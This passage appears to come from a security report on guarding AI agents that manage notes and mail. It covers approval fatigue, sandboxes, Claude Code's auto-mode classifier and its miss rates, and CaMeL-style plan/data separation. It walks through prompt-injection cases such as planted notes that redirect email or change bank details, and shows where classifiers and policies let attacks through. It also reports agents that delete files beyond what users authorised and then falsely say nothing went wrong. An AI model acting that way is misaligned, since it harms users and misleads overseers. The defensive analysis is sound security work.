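The name "Accept edits" is misleading because the mode also accepts ordinary delete commands, so someone who opens a notes folder in this mode has agreed to deletions too.

### Asking before each action

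In Claude Code's manual mode, the user answers a prompt before most edits, commands and network requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Neither figure alone shows that users were careless, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

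An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is called approval fatigue: people give each prompt less attention as they see more of them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify changing its default. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

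Part of the problem is that approval prompts can omit what the user needs to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

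The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
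| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information was clearly associated with better decisions. The last improvement is less certain, since the statistical range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users, who rarely see such requests. Answering 100 of these detailed prompts would take about 55 minutes, so they are practical only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

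### Confining the agent to a sandbox

A sandbox replaces many approval prompts with limits that the user sets once. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets commands change files only in the working folder and routes network traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to approved domains. The operating system enforces these limits on every program a command starts.

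Claude Code can then run commands inside the boundary without asking, and ask only when a command needs something outside it. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox needs both network and file limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any private file it can read, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

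Users may turn off a protection that blocks their ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing file access. In 41 of them, the sandbox was either too strict for legitimate work or too permissive within its limits. Repeated offers to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox led some users to disable it.

In a personal knowledge system, the valuable material is usually inside the sandbox. A sandbox around a notes folder protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still delete every note. The sandbox also doesn't limit a mail connector, which acts on the mail provider's servers.

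### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow the agent to read and search files and to edit files in the working folder. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to an action classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks them. It evaluates what the agent is about to do, whereas injection classifiers scan incoming text.

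The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results because they can contain planted instructions. But the classifier then can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

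The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of unauthorised ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of unauthorised ones.

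Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful actions and 99,900 harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 93 | 7 | about 8,500 | 99% |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 400 | 83% |

The second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through ten more harmful actions. Most of the remaining alarms are false, but a block usually leads only to a retry, because Claude receives the refusal and tries another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At these rates, someone whose agent takes 1,000 actions a week would get about four false alarms a week, and one harmful action would get through about every six weeks.

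The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to it. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, just as someone who says "tidy my notes" has not agreed to delete the originals.

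Results look better in tests against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so most of that protection came from the models.

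Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when the user's request was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job", in an environment where similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers designed their requests to be hard, so they caution that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic also changed the classifier after the test.

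Part of the gap between 81.0% and 70.3% comes from edits inside the working folder, which the classifier never reviewed. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control. An agent in auto mode could therefore overwrite a note without review, and many people keep no version history from which to restore it. Anthropic's documentation still included the exemption in November 2026.

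Auto mode is a clear improvement for people who approve nearly everything. In the experiment, paid testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

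### What a sound gate needs

An action has to wait until the approval prompt is answered. Notion AI's prompt failed because Notion had already saved the edit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that correcting mistakes afterwards is a poor substitute for waiting. They gave agents 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. When the agent saw the changes afterwards and could undo them itself, 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. That fell to 7.8% with their own gate, Caper, which had a separate model review the changes before they became permanent.

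The reviewer, whether a person or a model, needs evidence of what the action will do. The same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. Caper therefore runs each command in a copy of the workspace with the network switched off, and gives the reviewer a short report of the changed files, protected files read and attempted connections. In the same tasks, harm fell from 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode to 6.9% when Caper replaced its classifier. Both conditions used the same agent and the same reviewing model, which makes the effect of better evidence fairly clear. However, the reviewer was an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% does not measure Anthropic's usual setup.

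An approval prompt for an email should show the full address of every recipient, the whole text, and attachments that the user can open. The dialog in the WhatsApp attack showed a number and "Hi" while the stolen chats were out of view. The approval should apply only to the version the user saw. If the agent changes the recipient or attachment afterwards, the program should ask for approval again.

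The program that carries out an action should write the approval prompt, because it has the actual recipient, file and operation. The agent can add its reasons next to these details, but its account must not be the only description of the action, since a hijacked or mistaken agent may describe it wrongly. In one case from Zhong and colleagues' collection, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% and made false claims about what had happened in another 11%.

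Finally, a program outside the model has to enforce the gate. Auto mode's classifier follows an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time. Compaction can therefore remove the instruction, as probably happened to Summer Yue's. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises users to add a deny rule, which Claude Code stores in its settings and applies in every mode.

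### Asking only about irreversible or outward actions

Approval fatigue is a reason for an agent to save its questions for actions that the user cannot undo or that affect other people. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) already considered an action's possible consequences and whether it could be undone when they decided on permissions. The study proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, and that agents ask for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

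But showing people fewer approval prompts does not guarantee that they make better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

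One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 approved eight of the requested actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Although this group had only 10 prompts, it blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions (53.9%) and approved nearly half of them.

A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Standing rules help only if people are willing to choose "never", and few people in this group were willing to do so.

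Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants had no real files or money at risk, and 18 prompts are too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured. Even so, about a third of the first two groups approved a prompt that plainly described the permanent deletion of the timesheet.

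The main reason to ask users for approval less often is therefore to give them time to check each request. A user who gets three prompts a day can spend half a minute on each and open the attachment, but a user who gets 100 cannot. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed designs for approving actions and found only one that was reported to combine few interruptions with strong security. That design screens each action for risk before deciding whether to ask the user. As of May 2026, none of the products in the survey used it.

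Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible or as sending data out. Yan's classifier, which sorted tools by their descriptions, failed to stop 14% of the tools in a category the user had banned. A web search sent a client list out of Notion, even though searching looks like reading. When it is unclear whether a tool sends data out, it is safer to assume that it does.

### Gates for notes and mail

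Most changes to notes need no prompt if they remain reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's edits and deletions in a separate layer. The agent sees its changes as if they had been applied, but the original files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. The agent cannot accept them itself. YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive locations, because it cannot undo a leak.

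On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed user input 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, but they were still pending the user's review. YoloFS runs on Linux and is meant for programmers, but a notes application could offer the same protection by saving an agent's edits as a proposed version next to the current one.

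The user would then see one preview at the end instead of a prompt for each edit. For William Baude's page numbers, the preview could have shown one edited file and a list of deleted ones, and a deleted syllabus would have stood out. A wrong page number would be harder to spot. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people supervising a programming agent, found that participants were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible error. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A preview should therefore list deletions first, along with changes to files the user never mentioned.

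OWASP suggests having the user send each email the agent drafts. This prevents the agent from sending mail itself only if the connector's permissions let it save drafts but not send them. The user should send the draft from the mail application, which displays the actual recipients and attachments. The user also needs to know what an attachment contains, because a report for an auditor can look right and still include the raw invoices.

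Deletions suit batch review. If an agent wants to remove 300 old messages, the program can group them by sender, show how many are in each group, and let the user open any group before approving the list. One larger decision may also get more attention than 300 small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they probably reject many of those plans because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Someone checking 300 messages will still overlook a few, so the program should keep deleted messages in the trash long enough for the user to notice if one is missing.

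## CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

An approval step works only if a person or a reviewing model recognises the harmful action. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), depends much less on this. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any mail or notes, so text planted in them cannot add a step. Ordinary software then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each tool call. In the published results for GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks than without CaMeL.

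### Two models with different powers

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads mail and web pages but has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program between the two models, carries out the privileged model's requests and stores the results in named variables.

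Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it in a variable. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores its summary in a second variable and displays it to the user. The privileged model receives only the variables' names. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model cannot delete anything.

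Willison's one exception allows the quarantined model to return an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list and contains no instruction.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that passed outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could still plant an email that leads the model to write a summary persuading the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

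### From a request to a program

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a complete program. Willison (2025) reproduces the CaMeL paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document.

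Before anything opens the notes, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified version might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It finds the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which must return a value of the requested type, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the value without showing it to the privileged model.

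It also attaches labels to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The paper calls these labels capabilities. When a program derives a new value from older ones, the interpreter has to combine their labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rules. For a value z made from x and y:

trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

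readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One untrusted source therefore makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Bob, Ana and the user may read the notes, but only Ana and the user may read a budget, a report based on both may go to Ana but not to Bob. These labels stay attached when the text is reworded, like the source fields that Xu and colleagues proposed for memories.

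The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. The policy might always allow reading the notes, but allow an email only if the address is trusted or every recipient already has permission to read the attachment. If neither condition holds, the software can ask the user.

Willison points out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model has the easier task, so it could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company running the larger planning model would then receive the request about Bob but not the meeting notes.

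### What poisoned notes can still change

Suppose the meeting notes are in a shared file, and an attacker has added a line giving their own address as Bob's. The quarantined model returns that address. Without labels, the program then runs as written and sends the document to the attacker. The attacker has changed only a value that one of the steps uses, not the steps or their order. Debenedetti and colleagues identified this flaw in Willison's original proposal.

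*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow from data flow. A fixed plan protects the control flow, meaning which actions run and under what conditions, but not the data that goes into those actions.

CaMeL's labels mark the false address as untrusted, because it came from a file that other people can edit, and show that the attacker is not one of the document's permitted readers. The interpreter therefore stops the email and can ask the user about it.

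An attacker could leave the address alone and change the document's name to that of the user's tax return. Only the user may read the tax return, so the check blocks the email again, even though Bob's address is correct. But if the attacker names another file that Bob may already open, the email passes the check and Bob gets the wrong document, which is a nuisance but exposes nothing new to him.

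CaMeL gives legitimate notes the same labels as poisoned ones. If the notes contain Bob's real address but Bob doesn't yet have access to the document, the interpreter has to pause for the user's approval, because the labels record where the address came from, not whether it is correct. Taking the address from a trusted address book would avoid this step.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how often labels matter. They examined 144 pairs from the banking part of AgentDojo, each combining a user task with an attack. In 97 pairs, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a transfer when the user had asked for a summary of transactions. A fixed plan generally stops those attacks without labels. In the other 47, the plan could already contain every action the attack needed.

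### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with an undefended agent running the same model.

| | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task. The comparison is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the undefended agent themselves but could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. GPT-4o is an old model that follows planted instructions far more often than current models do, so CaMeL would prevent fewer attacks on a newer model.

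Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Turning on the policy checks stopped every attack but roughly halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5% with both models. A more capable model is unlikely to recover most of that loss, because no plan can complete a task that the policy forbids.

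*SPA* (2026) measures the effect of the labels separately from that of planning first. Its agent, which also plans before it reads, completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.4% to 0.0%. The benchmark, AgentDojo, probably understates what labels contribute, because many of its attacks try to make the agent take an extra action, which a fixed plan already prevents. An attacker who knew that the plan was fixed would instead target the values in it, as in the false address for Bob.

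Much of the loss in completed tasks also comes from the particular policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement software. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under a strict policy, which blocked any consequential action once the context contained untrusted text, and 62.5% under a policy based more closely on where data came from. Attack success rates were nearly the same, at 0.6% and 0.9%.

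A much simpler defence does better than CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. Their agent completed 74.1% of tasks, and no attack succeeded. However, they concluded that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to tell good defences apart. The filter caught these particular attacks, but researchers have broken many filters with attacks written specifically for them. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but it did so by enforcing rules that new wording alone would not get around, provided that the labels, policies and interpreter are correct.

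Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter labels data. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes", changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the marker is still "yes". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the marker keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance isn't low. Developers can repair such gaps, and Garby and colleagues built an interpreter whose label rules they proved correct with a proof checker. But CaMeL's guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong.

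### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues concede, in a passage Willison quotes, that users must specify and maintain the policies on which tools are harmless, which addresses to trust and who may read each file. Willison writes that this makes him "deeply nervous", because he has trouble thinking through such rules himself after two decades of involvement in application security.

A vendor could supply reasonable defaults. Google Drive already records who may open each file, and an address book could serve as the list of trusted recipients. Defaults are harder to set for a folder of Obsidian notes, because the files have no list of permitted readers and old notes rarely record their sources. Trusting the whole folder would include every clipped article, but if the default were to trust none of it, the agent would have to ask about actions based on the user's own plans.

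### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

When a user asks an agent to "do the things on Alice's list", the privileged model cannot plan those tasks in advance, because the list is in an email it is not allowed to read.

Garby and colleagues describe a task that required CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so the file's contents could determine which tools ran. With policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way. The privileged model can therefore undo the separation between plan and data when it tries to complete such a task, leaving the policy checks as the only protection.

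Their own agent, Randori, handles such tasks with an explicit step that marks a file's contents as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the text with a false payment request. Labels could prevent this only by blocking any payment based on the file, including a legitimate one.

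CaMeL is even harder to apply to agents that work through a screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted it to computer use by making the planner allow for cookie banners, failed clicks and other unexpected events in advance. The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models they tested. It also ran without data policies, because the same "click" action could open a note or delete it, depending on where it lands. An agent that operates a notes application through its screen interface would therefore have a fixed plan but little of the protection that data labels give.

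### What the labels let through

CaMeL restricts an agent's actions, but it usually permits a misleading answer to the user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which describes another label-based design, gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asked an agent to book one hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the policy rightly allowed the user to read public reviews.

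That case was harmless, but a summary of poisoned meeting notes could contain a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details. The user might then type those details into a new request, and the software would trust them because they came from the user.

Labels don't correct the agent's own mistakes either. Kolluri and colleagues say these defences cannot guarantee safety when a model misunderstands a task. If the privileged model interprets "tidy my notes" as a request to delete the originals, the deletion is part of a trusted plan, and a policy based on trust would allow it. A version history would do more to protect the notes in that case. CaMeL also assumes the tools are trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop a malicious MCP server whose tool descriptions go straight to the planner.

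### Asking the user less often

CaMeL interrupts its user more than an agent that never asks for approval. But a design with labels can interrupt less than an agent that asks before every consequential action, because the software can show that some actions are safe without asking the user.

Kolluri and colleagues, a team mostly from Microsoft, measured this with an agent called Prudentia. It builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft design that plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results in variables. The FIDES planner may open a variable when it needs the contents, but the software then treats its later decisions as untrusted, so consequential actions may need approval. Prudentia also gives the planner the policies, so it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily.

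The next table shows results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The middle column is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Adds labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

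With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). Labels therefore reduced the number of approvals considerably, and a planner that knew the rules reduced it further.

Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job. But if an attacker adds an eleventh job to the list, the same approval covers it. The experiment had no real users. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any action that came from planted text, but the studies of approval prompts suggest that people often would not. An endorsement prompt would at least have to show the full list and who wrote it.

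### Rules on tool calls without data tracking

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL because it checks tool calls without tracking where their data came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that name a tool and limit its inputs, such as allowing Slack messages only to one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each change mathematically. The change takes effect automatically if the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed. Otherwise, it needs approval.

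In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval to use more tools. Once it finds the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow only that recipient, which requires no approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, but the agent would need further approval to send mail. Adding permissions along the way lets Progent handle a task whose steps CaMeL's planner could not have written in advance.

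On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even when the researchers automatically approved every expansion. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks.

The request about Bob shows Progent's main weakness. The first rules might let the agent send mail to any address, because Bob's is not yet known. After reading the poisoned notes, the model could narrow the rule to the attacker's address. This change would take effect without approval, because the check only compares what the old and new rules allow, not where the address came from. With a stricter first rule, the change would need the user's approval, but the user would still have to notice that the address was wrong.

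*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) covers malicious tools, whereas CaMeL assumes that tools are not malicious. It examines what a tool does in a test environment before the agent may use it, then checks each call against the current task. Deochake works for the security company SentinelOne. One rule blocks unauthorised network traffic after an agent has read sensitive data. This is a rough substitute for tracking the data, because the rule considers the order of actions and not whether the message contained the private text.

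ToolGuardian used the tools' descriptions and observed behaviour to reject six of eight malicious tools. It rejected none of the eight harmless ones, but restricted all of them. It also judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but the researchers had designed those scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar tasks.

### The closest consumer product

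Google's Chrome browser uses part of the idea. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that can veto each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so an instruction planted on a page cannot reach it directly. Google says Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic, and Google Cloud links it to Chrome's auto browse feature.

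Unlike CaMeL's planner, which never sees outside text, Chrome's planning model still reads web pages as it works, and Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. Chrome's critic is closer to the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode, which also works without the text of tool results. The critic judges whether an action serves the user's goal, so it might approve an email that fits the request but goes to a forged address.

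Chrome also limits data flow by restricting the agent to websites relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent may read some sites and act on others, so data can go only to the sites it may act on. The first version used a single list for both reading and acting. These limits apply to whole websites, not individual values, so they could not distinguish Bob's address from an attacker's address on the same page. No consumer assistant for notes or mail appears to use CaMeL's full combination of a fixed plan, a quarantined reader and labels on every value.

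## Dividing access so that no agent holds every power

A user who can't get an assistant built like CaMeL can still divide the work among several agents and give each one only part of the access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post from October of that year, gives a test for where to divide it. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

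- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (for example, by editing a file) or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as one context, so an agent that restarts with an empty context begins a new session. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

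Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads and answers a user's mail. A spam message could make it forward the contents of the inbox, but removing any one property stops the attack.

| Properties kept | Limit on Email-Bot |
|---|---|
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |
| B and C | It reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends |
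| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment |

### Comparison with the lethal trifecta

A and B correspond to the trifecta's untrusted content and private data, but C also covers changes such as deleting notes. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this addition but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads a stranger's text and can act on it may do harm without any private data, and he thought an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

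Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore act only where nothing important to the user's security is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule consistent, but the result now depends heavily on what people count as sensitive. Suppose an agent reads web pages and can overwrite a notes folder but not read it. Someone who takes B to mean only private data would count two properties and let the agent run, but under Ayzenberg's definition it has all three. For notes and mail, it is safer to count anything the owner would mind losing as sensitive.

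An agent that follows the rule can still cause a serious accident. William Baude's agent apparently worked only on his own files, so it had B and C but not A, and it still deleted his syllabus. Meta says the rule does not cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, among other problems, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Text that travels between agents

A group of agents can break the rule even when each agent follows it, because they pass text to one another. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested this on a simulated accounts office with five agents, none of which had all three properties. One read suppliers' email, another checked invoices against the firm's records, and a coordinator could change payees at the bank.

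Alhindi sent the office a genuine-looking invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The email and invoice agents passed the note to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those. The attacker received no money, because the office had approved each invoice before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

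To find such problems in advance, Alhindi traces where text can go. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if an agent *a* that can change things or send them out is in both groups:

a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P)

The remedy was to replace the email agent with a small program that contained no model and extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. After that change, the note reached no agent in 40 runs. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. A current model might obey such a note less often, but the routes between the agents would be the same.

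A program can extract the total from an invoice, but it can't summarise an essay. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested a design that still uses a model to read. Their reader agent received the email but could not send any. A separate actor agent could send email but received only the reader's summary. Cheng and Tsao both work at a laboratory of Trend Micro, which sells security products.

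Cheng and Tsao used 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent. Two succeeded when the work was split between two agents, one of which read the content and summarised it. None succeeded when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields. With fixed fields but no split, 92 succeeded. However, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries even with both defences, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive summarising. A summary of a web page should therefore be treated with the same caution as the page itself.

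### A notes vault with three agents

An example vault has five folders: Clippings for saved web pages, Holding for summaries of those pages, Notes, Diary, and Outbox for messages waiting to go out. The user saves web pages with an ordinary browser tool, so no agent needs web access to collect them. Three agents divide the work.

| | Reader | Librarian | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folders | Clippings and Holding | Notes, Diary and Outbox | Outbox |
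| Tools | Read a page, write a summary | Search, read and edit notes, propose deletions, write a message | Look up a contact, create a plain-text draft |
| Scopes | Read Clippings, add files to Holding | Read and edit Notes, read Diary, add files to Outbox | Read Outbox and contacts, create drafts, but not read or send mail |
| Network access | None | None | The mail service's contacts and drafts only |
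| Review gate | The user checks each summary before moving it to Notes | The user approves deletions and gets a list of edits | The user opens the draft in the mail application and sends it |
| Properties | A | B and C | B |

The reader writes files only to a folder where a bad file does little damage. Incoming mail belongs in Clippings too, because anyone can send it. The user or an ordinary program can copy a message there when an agent needs to read it.

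The limits have to hold even if the model ignores them. Each agent can run under its own operating system account, with rights only to the folders listed. For mail, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take. If the mail service has no scope that allows drafting but not sending, a small program can hold the access token and give the sender only the draft function.

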